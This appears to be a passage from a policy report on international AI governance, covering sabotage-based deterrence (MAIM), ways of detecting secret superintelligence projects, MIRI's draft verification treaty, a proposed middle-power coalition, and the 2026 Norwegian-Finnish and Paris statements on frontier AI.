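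Delaney suggests that sabotage could also damage trust. If China had tampered with an American model, or merely claimed to have, the United States might not dare to use that model in its armed forces. A false claim would take China almost no effort, though American officials would soon learn to discount such claims if they never found any tampering.

### Sabotage that leads to war

An attack on a superpower's data centres could provoke a much larger one. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the American nuclear posture review of 2018 said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja used much the same American threat as proof that ambiguity can deter, but that threat deters the kind of attack on which MAIM depends.

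In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He repeats a warning from the RAND commentary he co-wrote that two states watching each other for an ill-defined moment of danger would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that without agreed steps and inspections, frightened governments would still attack, but with less warning and worse information. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) supports part of this argument. It points out that the usual reasons for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, are also reasons for a rival to fight rather than lose. Still, MAIM could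 add to the danger, because a published doctrine of sabotage might prompt governments to prepare attacks they would otherwise never have planned.

Delaney has estimated probabilities for the points in dispute, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives about a 60 percent chance that it would set American AI back by at least six months. If it did that, he gives about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as its proponents expect.

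His figures also imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down. The United States might keep building under attack without going to war. But for every three cases in which the threat works, there would be two in which China carries it out and it fails. All three estimates are personal judgments. If each were ten points higher, the chance of success would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 percent.

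### A leader beyond reach

Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might be able to block any attempt at sabotage. Deterrence would therefore stop working at a point that neither side could identify in advance, and the leader would have an incentive to hurry once it thought it was close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this objection directly. Their closest reply is that states should act while the project is still exposed, either during a recursion or at an earlier threshold that leaves a wider margin. This works only if the watching state notices in time.

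Both the objection and the case for sabotage are weaker if nuclear weapons would still deter a state with superintelligence, as Fearon argues they would in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A nuclear-armed laggard would then be safe anyway, so it would have little reason to risk war over a data centre, apart from the fear that the AI will escape control. A state without nuclear weapons has the most reason to act early.

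### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr would prefer the superpowers to promise not to attack each other's AI, as part of an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Each side would also gather better intelligence on the other's progress, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and above all make its society harder to damage. This last effort would cover infrastructure, cybersecurity, disaster recovery and work on controlling AI.

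He also interprets the Cold War differently from Hendrycks and colleagues. He thinks MAD kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being attacked, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal way to keep order.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND, proposes a similar plan. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who was ahead or how fast AI advanced. The plan is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience also helps a country compete, because long-run success depends on the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

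In the model, resilience protects the weaker side's position after the rival succeeds. If the weaker side's chance of winning a later war were 0.3 instead of 0.05, its threat of that war would be worth 0.3 × 80 − 10 = 14. Peace would then be worth 34 even if the rival's success were certain, so the weaker side would have no reason to attack.

States cannot fully adopt both approaches. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification as a sign of hostile intent. The choice depends largely on how fast superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects thousands of small advances, uneven across fields, and no single moment when one state could dominate the rest. If he is right, states have time to build resilience, and there is no obvious moment for sabotage. If AI research suddenly speeds up, promises of restraint will face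 the same commitment problem as any other bargain, and a society can't rebuild its infrastructure in a few months.

### Sabotage by a state far behind

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM for superpowers. They group "small pariah states" with terrorists as rogue actors whom others should keep from getting AI chips. A small state could still use the lower steps of the escalation ladder. Poor countries can become skilled at hacking, as North Korea has shown by stealing billions of dollars that way, and one well-placed insider might do more harm than an air strike.

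A much weaker state would gain less from successful sabotage than a superpower would. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in early 2025. A six-month delay could close a gap of that size. After the same delay, a country five years behind would still be four and a half years behind, and its sabotage might mainly benefit whichever power was in second place. Delay would help it only if something else could happen in the meantime, such as an agreement or an advance in AI safety.

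A state without a frontier AI project would also have little to bargain with. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China offered to do the same, but such a state could not make that offer. Its rival could not retaliate by sabotaging a frontier project, but could retaliate against anything else the state has. Iran struck American data centres only when it was already at war.

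Preventive war would be an even worse choice. If the weaker side's chance of winning today is 0.1 instead of 0.4, war in the model is worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, and the weaker side accepts whatever the rival offers. It would choose war over receiving all of today's 20 only if its chance of winning were above 0.3. The states most likely to attack are therefore those that are losing ground but can still fight. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's AI. But Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, which most countries equally far behind in AI lack.

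A weaker state may lose the option of sabotage as the leader's AI improves, because that AI could find intruders and repair faulty software faster than the weaker state could find new ways in. The weaker state would therefore have to act early, when it knows least about whether the project is dangerous and when other governments are most likely to condemn the attack. Abecassis's earlier red lines would suit it better, because a small intelligence service can spot a vast new data centre more easily than a change in how a laboratory does its research. But few weak states could enforce such a line alone, and a threat backed by many governments would be harder to dismiss.

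## Detecting a secret superintelligence project

Governments can enforce a limit on AI only if they can find out when someone breaks it. Early detection mainly gives a weaker party time to respond. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), the largest AI data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A government that notices one when builders clear the ground has at least a year to negotiate, find allies or prepare its defences.

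Detection also gives a weak state evidence to show others. Few governments would act on a small state's suspicion, but they can buy the same satellite photograph and check it. Evidence can also trigger commitments made in advance, such as sanctions that begin once inspectors confirm a forbidden site. Such commitments help a weak state because its partners agree what to do before the rival can pressure them one at a time.

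Detection offers protection only if somebody acts on it. In 2007 Israel concluded that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor, and bombed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites the case to show how intelligence agencies can uncover undeclared nuclear sites. A state with the same intelligence but no capable air force would have had to persuade someone else to act.

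### Chips, power and buildings

With today's methods, a superintelligence project would need thousands of specialised chips. Researchers count them in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Only a few companies make such chips, so most sales leave records. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number sets a rough but very high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is.

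Chip companies and the governments that can compel them to share their sales records have the best sales data. Most small states can see only published totals. The Netherlands is an exception because ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is based there.

The chips also need a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The local utility would notice this, and foreign analysts could see the transmission lines in satellite images. A government could avoid the grid by generating its own power, since some naval reactors produce as much. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 10 megawatts, which is easy to mistake for the demand of a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. To tell them apart, a foreign state would have to request or steal the utility's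 records.

A small state's best way to detect a secret project is to look for its buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 chips could fit into 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

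In a single test on data centres that nobody had tried to hide, software that searched satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might be able to hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a determined state could put 100,000 chips under the sea, though only under demanding conditions.

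Searching for visible sites is fairly cheap. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes buying images from companies such as Airbus, ordering new ones and searching free ones on Google Earth. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers quickly recognised the buildings from above. A small foreign ministry can do what this non-profit did. Few countries have enough power for several gigawatt-scale data centres, which also narrows the search for the very largest sites (Epoch AI, 2025).

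### Researchers and informants

A secret project has to take skilled people away from other work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Intelligence agencies could watch for sudden changes in what these people do.

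A small state can detect some signs of a secret project from public sources. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A similar drop in published AI research would be harder to interpret today, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

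Informants can reveal what goes on inside a building. Even a secret data centre needs technicians, suppliers and cooling engineers, any of whom might talk. Large intelligence services can recruit them, while a small state mostly has to wait for someone to come forward. It can offer asylum, but an informant who fears a great power may prefer another great power's protection.

### Signs that stay hidden

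Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's amount. On that trend, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would, for the same training time, take about 3,300 next year and about 40 in five years. Within a year the site would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

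Outsiders can read published research, but they need an informant or a successful hack to learn about a secret improvement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states are obeying limits on research, including some aimed at covert projects. It ranks them by an informal judgment of their benefits and drawbacks.

A state could also run a secret project on chips that everyone already knows about. A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is running existing models for customers or training a new one. The operator knows which it is doing, and the host government can ask. Foreign analysts may not even know which company is using the data centre. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that AI companies sometimes keep their rental deals secret.

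The hardest sign to detect is a model that its developer uses only internally. The developer could use a finished model for AI research without releasing it, buying more chips or building a new facility. A host government could require the developer to report this, but a foreign state would need a spy or an informant. A state without large intelligence services would probably know only what the developer chose to disclose.

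### How well rivals can observe each other

MAIM, the proposal to deter superintelligence projects with threats of sabotage, requires the United States and China each to know when the other is close to superintelligence. The AI Frontiers article on MAIM's observability problem argues that both would often get this wrong. It says that governments focus too much on chips, computing power and data centres, and could miss advances in algorithms or in the use of data. They would also have to watch many laboratories at scattered sites, where a breakthrough might happen faster than they could confirm it. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to steal it, so the monitoring could itself cause a crisis.

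False alarms and missed advances could both be disastrous. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage it. If Washington missed a powerful new design, it might not act at all. The article's main example of a missed advance is R1, a model released in January 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 needed much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models, and it surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

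Much more has become public about data centres since the article appeared in August 2025. That November, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a map of 13 of the largest American AI sites, checked using satellite images and permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on permits and company statements. The article's worries about speed and espionage are therefore less serious for the largest buildings, because construction takes at least a year and anyone can buy the images.

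Its concern about dispersal is better supported. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites Epoch AI has located house only 15 percent of frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. But Epoch AI warned that data centres below 100 megawatts could together provide a lot of computing power.

Counting chips may still be useful despite R1. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). By their figures, 1,000 H100 chips could do that in about 47 days. Satellites might miss a cluster that small, but a government with good chip sales records might detect it.

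The article's pessimism is most justified for internal deployment. Outsiders cannot tell from maps of data centres what unreleased models are doing, and they still depend heavily on developers' own accounts. A rival that waited for a public release would leave the timing of its warning to the developer.

### What an alarm shows

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has a secret project. Its analysts have a test that raises an alarm 80 percent of the time if there is a project and 10 percent of the time if there isn't. In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a project, and the test would detect 40 of them. It would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950 cases. The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore

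40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30, or 30 percent.

The alarm makes it six times as likely as before that a project exists, but there is still probably no project. The alarm justifies steps that do little harm if it is false, such as ordering more images, questioning suppliers, warning partners and asking the rival for an explanation. It is a poor basis for sabotage, because the target would be innocent seven times out of ten.

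A government that feared extinction might still want to attack a site that had only a 30 percent chance of hiding a real project. If it compared only the two possible mistakes, it would attack when it thought missing a real project was more than 2.3 times as bad as attacking an innocent site. This assumes that the attack would work and that there is no time to learn more. If the suspected site were a building two years from completion, the government could wait for a second sign.

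A second, independent test with the same error rates would confirm 32 of the 40 genuine alarms but only nine or ten of the 95 false ones. After two alarms, the probability of a secret project would be about 77 percent, which is high enough to justify demanding an inspection, or imposing sanctions if the rival refuses one. If the second test were negative, the probability would fall to about 9 percent.

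*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this use of several methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. Combining methods helps less when they share the same weaknesses. For example, a new aluminium smelter could set off both a heat sensor and a survey of power lines. If a false alarm on the first test raised the chance of one on the second from 10 to 50 percent, two alarms would make a secret project only about 40 percent likely. An informant's report would therefore usually add more evidence than another photograph of the same site.

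Allies may also interpret the same alarm differently. A government that initially put the chance of a secret project at 1 percent would raise its estimate to only 7 percent after one alarm and 39 percent after two independent ones. A weak state trying to rally such governments needs evidence they can check for themselves.

### MIRI's proposed verification system

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would replace some of this guesswork with declarations and inspections. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence until it could be built safely.

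The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods and get permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could train existing models further, using up to 10²³ FLOP for each.

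Governments would then have to find the chips. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be at a declared site. Each state would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the ban, and set a target date for registering each:

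| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration | Usefulness of satellite and aerial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Little or none |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Little or none |

At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check what the chips were doing. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some to see whether the results matched. Training a model currently requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

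The coalition would rely partly on informants to find undeclared sites. The draft forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a violation in good faith and cancels contracts that would stop them from speaking. Governments would also offer asylum to informants and their families. The draft does not offer rewards, which some states might see as paying their citizens to betray them.

Any member of the coalition could request an inspection of a suspected site. If the executive council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the banned level of training in little more than a day, so inspectors would need to find it before training began.

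The draft gives small members little power over this process. The council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The coalition's technical staff would have to give both countries everything they learned, but would have no equivalent duty to other members. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, while a search of 1,000 suspicious buildings with a 10 percent false-alarm rate could produce about 100 false alarms.

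### The authors' doubts

Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses and admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and probably those of 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their draft gives states 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit, but its appendix allows two years for the smallest, which seems more realistic.

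Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about states that help hide their own projects. A government could search private companies thoroughly while overlooking a military base. The agencies that would normally uncover an illegal cluster would then be protecting it. They expect foreign intelligence to notice a large effort, but say that a few researchers using ordinary computers could escape attention.

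The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, partly because it could make small clusters dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of such a system to fail as smaller clusters became dangerous. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would remain workable for longer.

The agreement is designed mainly to stop new training, so it would be less effective if existing models could already speed up AI research. Scher and colleagues did not think this was clearly the case in August 2025, and they were unsure how hard it would be to monitor the use of models for AI research. Their assumption looks weaker now that coding agents play an important role in AI engineering.

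Scher and colleagues also say that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and they repeated this in the version published in July 2026.

### Finding projects outside the coalition

Some countries might refuse to sign. MIRI argues in a post that a partial coalition could still detect and stop those countries' projects if it controlled the supply of chips. It would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, whose existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Non-members could try to rent computing power from members, but monitors would be watching those chips too.

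Members would also share intelligence, offer asylum to informants and forbid their citizens from helping banned projects abroad. If a non-member started buying smuggled chips and hiring AI researchers, the coalition would have two fairly independent signs to investigate. MIRI admits that the monitoring would cost small countries the most relative to their economies, because they have less intelligence infrastructure. It expects the major powers to do much of the early work.

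The argument is persuasive for a country that depends on imported chips, but less so for one that already has a large stock. Smugglers also get around export controls, and Scher and colleagues estimate that they have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Non-members would have no duty to admit inspectors, so the coalition would have to rely on intelligence, informants and whatever pressure it could apply.

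MIRI also assumes that both the United States and China are members. If one of them ran the secret project, the others would lose one of the two intelligence services the plan depends on most. If both stayed out, a coalition of smaller states could still buy satellite images and listen to informants. Some of those states also make essential products in the chip supply chain, so they could search their sales records and withhold supplies.

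## A coalition of middle powers to prevent superintelligence

States that make essential parts of the chip supply chain could use that position to do more than find secret projects. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that middle powers use their combined trade to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Middle powers here are countries that have significant economic or diplomatic influence but cannot compete alone with those two in AI. They would sign a binding agreement without waiting for either superpower.

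Scher and colleagues start from an agreement between the United States and China, and think the two countries could then bring in or suppress every other developer. The middle-power proposal would use similar monitoring rules, and addresses how weaker states could press others to accept them.

The proposal assumes that an AI race has a single winner. Once a state has automated every important step of AI research, the argument goes, its lead can only grow until it has a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose its will on everyone else. A middle power that had sided with the winner would have to hope that the winner respected its independence. This outcome is less certain if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter such a state. But the winner could also lose control of its AI, and no middle power could prevent that by choosing the right ally.

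### Penalties tied to red lines

Members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its parties to sell the most dangerous listed chemicals to states outside it. That ban cost the parties little because few of their businesses needed the trade. Restricting AI imports would cost members far more, because their banks, hospitals and software companies increasingly rely on American models.

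The agreement would also set red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each. If a state outside the monitoring system crossed the first line, members would tighten export controls. They would respond to more dangerous research with targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

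All members would apply each penalty together. A superpower would know in advance which penalties a given step would bring, and no single government could quietly waive them. Joint action is also meant to spread the harm from retaliation. If a superpower's retaliation caused 30 units of harm, one state acting alone would bear all 30, while ten members sharing it equally would bear 3 each. But the superpower chooses which members to retaliate against, so the harm would be shared equally only if the other members compensated those targeted.

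### The 20 percent rule

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments would not have to impose sanctions or provoke anyone to show that they were willing to join. The rule also avoids an argument about who counts as a middle power, a term that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes as contested.

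The most obvious founders are rich democracies with advanced industries. Rounded World Bank figures for 2024 give them the following weight:

| | GDP (trillions of dollars) | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 19.4 | 450 |
| Japan | 4.0 | 124 |
| Britain | 3.6 | 69 |
| Canada | 2.2 | 41 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 27 |
| South Korea | 1.7 | 52 |
| Together | About 33 | 763 |
| World | 111 | 8,140 |
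| Share of world | Just under 30 percent | About 9 percent |

The group passes the GDP test easily. Even if Japan, Britain and Canada stayed out, the rest would have just over 20 percent. The group fails the population test by about 865 million people.

India, with 1.45 billion people, could fill that gap alone and would raise the group's share of world population to about 27 percent. Without India, the group would need several large countries. Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria together would bring it only to about 19 percent, and adding Brazil would raise that to 21 percent. Pakistan's close military and economic ties to China may make this route harder.

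India could therefore ask for a lot in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol similarly could not take effect until industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States refused, the treaty needed Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. India's position would also make it the obvious target for a superpower that wanted to stop the coalition from taking effect.

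### How a superpower might come to join

As the coalition grew, its members could trade freely in AI technology with more countries, while countries outside it would lose suppliers and customers. According to the proposal, this would make joining steadily more attractive, eventually even to a superpower. Either superpower could then badly damage its rival's AI effort by joining, and the last holdout would be isolated from the rest of the world.

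The size of the economies involved makes this plausible. The six founders and India have about 33 percent of world GDP. If the United States joined them, China would face a bloc with 59 percent. If China joined instead, the United States would face one with about half.

The trailing superpower has more reason to join first. Suppose a halt that binds both superpowers is worth 50 to each. Continuing the race is worth 60 to the leader, because it expects to win, but only 30 to the trailing power. The trailing power would therefore already prefer the halt, while the leader would prefer it only if isolation reduced the value of racing by more than 10. By joining the coalition, the trailing power could help to isolate the leader.

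The first superpower to join takes a risk, because it gives up its own project before it knows whether isolation will stop the other superpower. It would be safer to join on the condition that its rival also stop, but then the coalition could not count on its help in pressuring that rival.

The coalition's leverage also depends on products that are hard to replace. These include the Dutch chip-printing machines and the specialised memory in AI processors, much of which South Korean companies make. Taiwan manufactures most of the processors but relies on the United States for its security, so it would be a very reluctant member. The coalition might therefore be able to reduce but not stop the supply of new American chips, and it could do nothing about chips already installed.

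### When victory looks close

The proposal itself warns that economic pressure may fail, because a superpower that thinks superintelligence is within reach might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. The coalition therefore has to act early.

Isolation deters a superpower more strongly when its project is further from completion. Suppose a superpower thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, so the race is worth 50 to it before any penalties. Suppose also that it loses 10 a year from isolation until it finishes the project. With eight years left, it would lose 80 and do better to stop, but with three years left, it would lose only 30 and carry on.

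In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic made this point about leaders who believe superintelligence is two to five years away. One of the proposal's authors agreed the point was reasonable and said it was why the agreement includes a right of self-defence. He added that economic measures might slow a superpower's project and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent, which he thought had a good chance of working.

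Delay can make the same sanctions more effective. If a shortage of chips stretched the project in the example from three years to six, isolation would cost 60, more than the race is worth. But the superpower would have to expect the delay, and sanctions would have to start before it had bought the chips it needed. North Korea built its nuclear arsenal under heavy sanctions because its leaders valued the weapons more than the trade, and a government that expected its project to let it dominate the world would value that project even more.

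### Pressure on individual members

A superpower could try to break up the coalition by threatening its members separately. The United States could do this in many ways because its partners depend on it for export markets, military protection and cloud services. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital companies that American firms would mostly have paid. Canada dropped the tax within days. The dispute involved only a few billion dollars and Canada had no coalition behind it, but the threat was also much smaller than those a ban on superintelligence would probably provoke.

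The same author called bilateral pressure a good objection and said there had been no time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that left. These could deter a government tempted by a favourable trade deal. But a government already under threat from Washington would be punished whether it stayed or left, and foreseeing this might keep it from joining.

His other answer was that the coalition needs governments that truly fear superintelligence. A government with shallower motives might sell its vote. One that expected even a well-controlled American superintelligence to end its independence would be much harder to tempt, because no offer could make up for that loss. But governments change at elections, and a superpower could wait for a less worried successor or support one.

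A government could share these fears and still leave the work to others. Suppose 20 states would each pay 2 units to join sanctions, and each state that joins raises the chance of stopping superintelligence by one percentage point. If each state values success at 100 units, it gains only 1 from its own participation, so it stays out. But if all 20 joined, each would pay 2 and gain 20.

The coalition's trade restrictions address this problem by making it costly to stay out. In the example, a state would join if exclusion from members' markets cost it more than 1. The entry rule also helps, but only when the agreement needs one more signature to take effect, because that signature is then worth far more than one percentage point. Earlier signatories have no such incentive, though they give up little until the agreement takes effect.

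### Claiming self-defence

The coalition would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which goes far beyond existing law. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but usually only one so close that nothing else could stop it. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. A training run in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be even harder to present as an attack, because its operators might sincerely intend to use it to cure diseases.

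A treaty binds only the states that join it, so an agreement among the members would leave the United States and China with all their existing legal protection against attack. The clause could still have a political effect, because members would have committed in advance not to condemn a strike.

MIRI's draft treaty has a comparable clause, *Article XII*, which also covers states outside the agreement. It requires credible evidence of a banned project and allows only necessary and proportionate action as a last resort. Except in emergencies, states would first try measures such as trade sanctions, freezing assets, refusing visas and appealing to the Security Council. An appeal to the Security Council would not help against the United States or China, because either could veto a resolution.

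The two clauses also differ in who would carry them out. A coalition led by the superpowers could stop a project in almost any other country, but a coalition of middle powers would have to attack a nuclear superpower. Few of the coalition's likely members could reach the targets with conventional weapons.

### Nuclear threats and a cheaper substitute

France, Britain and India have nuclear weapons and could threaten to use them against an AI project. A government would have to be close to certain of disaster before it carried out such a threat. Suppose it expects nuclear war with a superpower to leave its people a 10 percent chance of survival. Judging by survival alone, it would launch only if it thought the superintelligence was more than 90 percent likely to kill them, even assuming that the strike would stop the project. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable,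 but by this measure it is far too low to justify nuclear war.

Gallois would have answered that even a small chance of a strike can deter if it would do enough damage. But the superpower's leaders could reasonably think the chance too small to matter, for the same reasons Perrin doubted France would fire first.

Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a more modest use for nuclear weapons. It advises middle powers to keep a second-strike capability as leverage over how others build and use superintelligence. As with France's submarines, a threat to retaliate is more credible than a threat to strike first. Forethought also advises middle powers to invest in factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors that a country with advanced AI would want to buy, but does not recommend that they build frontier AI themselves.

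Another critic in the discussion expected middle powers to prefer weapons of mass destruction to a coalition. Such weapons might cost much less than an AI industry, and a state could connect them to a "fail-deadly" system that retaliates automatically if the state is destroyed. The state would also keep full control of its own policy, which it would partly give up in a coalition with security commitments. The critic thought this choice most likely where governments feared losing sovereignty more than extinction.

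How nuclear weapons compare in cost with AI computing depends on the kind of weapon. Britain has budgeted £31 billion for four new missile submarines, with another £10 billion in reserve. One gigawatt of AI computing costs roughly the same. A cruder arsenal would be much cheaper, but better sensors would make it easier to destroy. Most middle powers have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so starting a programme could provoke a preventive attack or sanctions from their allies.

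The weapons also would not protect a country if someone else's AI escaped control. A government worried mainly about extinction therefore still has reason to prefer the coalition, while one worried about domination may not.

### The Norwegian and Finnish statement

Governments have so far agreed to much less. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement on frontier AI at the United Nations General Assembly. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 initial signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

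The other signatory countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the World Bank's figures, the 20 countries have about 15 percent of world GDP and 6 percent of world population. If the Commission's signature counted for the whole EU, the shares would be about 24 and 9.5 percent. Either way, the signatories are far short of the coalition's population threshold.

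The statement asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before a model's release and evaluations by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise. It also asks members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability.

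The statement is not binding. It creates no agency, defines no capability thresholds and sets up no compulsory tests, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the statement does not ask for a slowdown. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls it "just a call to action", but says it may be a sign that middle powers are building the networks they need to work together.

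The founders disagree slightly about where to take it next. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but wanted to keep options open in case some states rejected anything run by the United Nations. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the issue because they are more focused.

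AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thought the statement was too timid. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could hold developers liable under existing laws, including those against hacking. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes him as saying that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour. Enforcing existing laws would be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but the EU could fine an American company only for conduct that European law covers, which may not include research inside a laboratory in California.

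### The follow-up in November

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting of governments and companies, which produced a second text, the Paris Call. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Neither the United States nor China is listed, but the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed.

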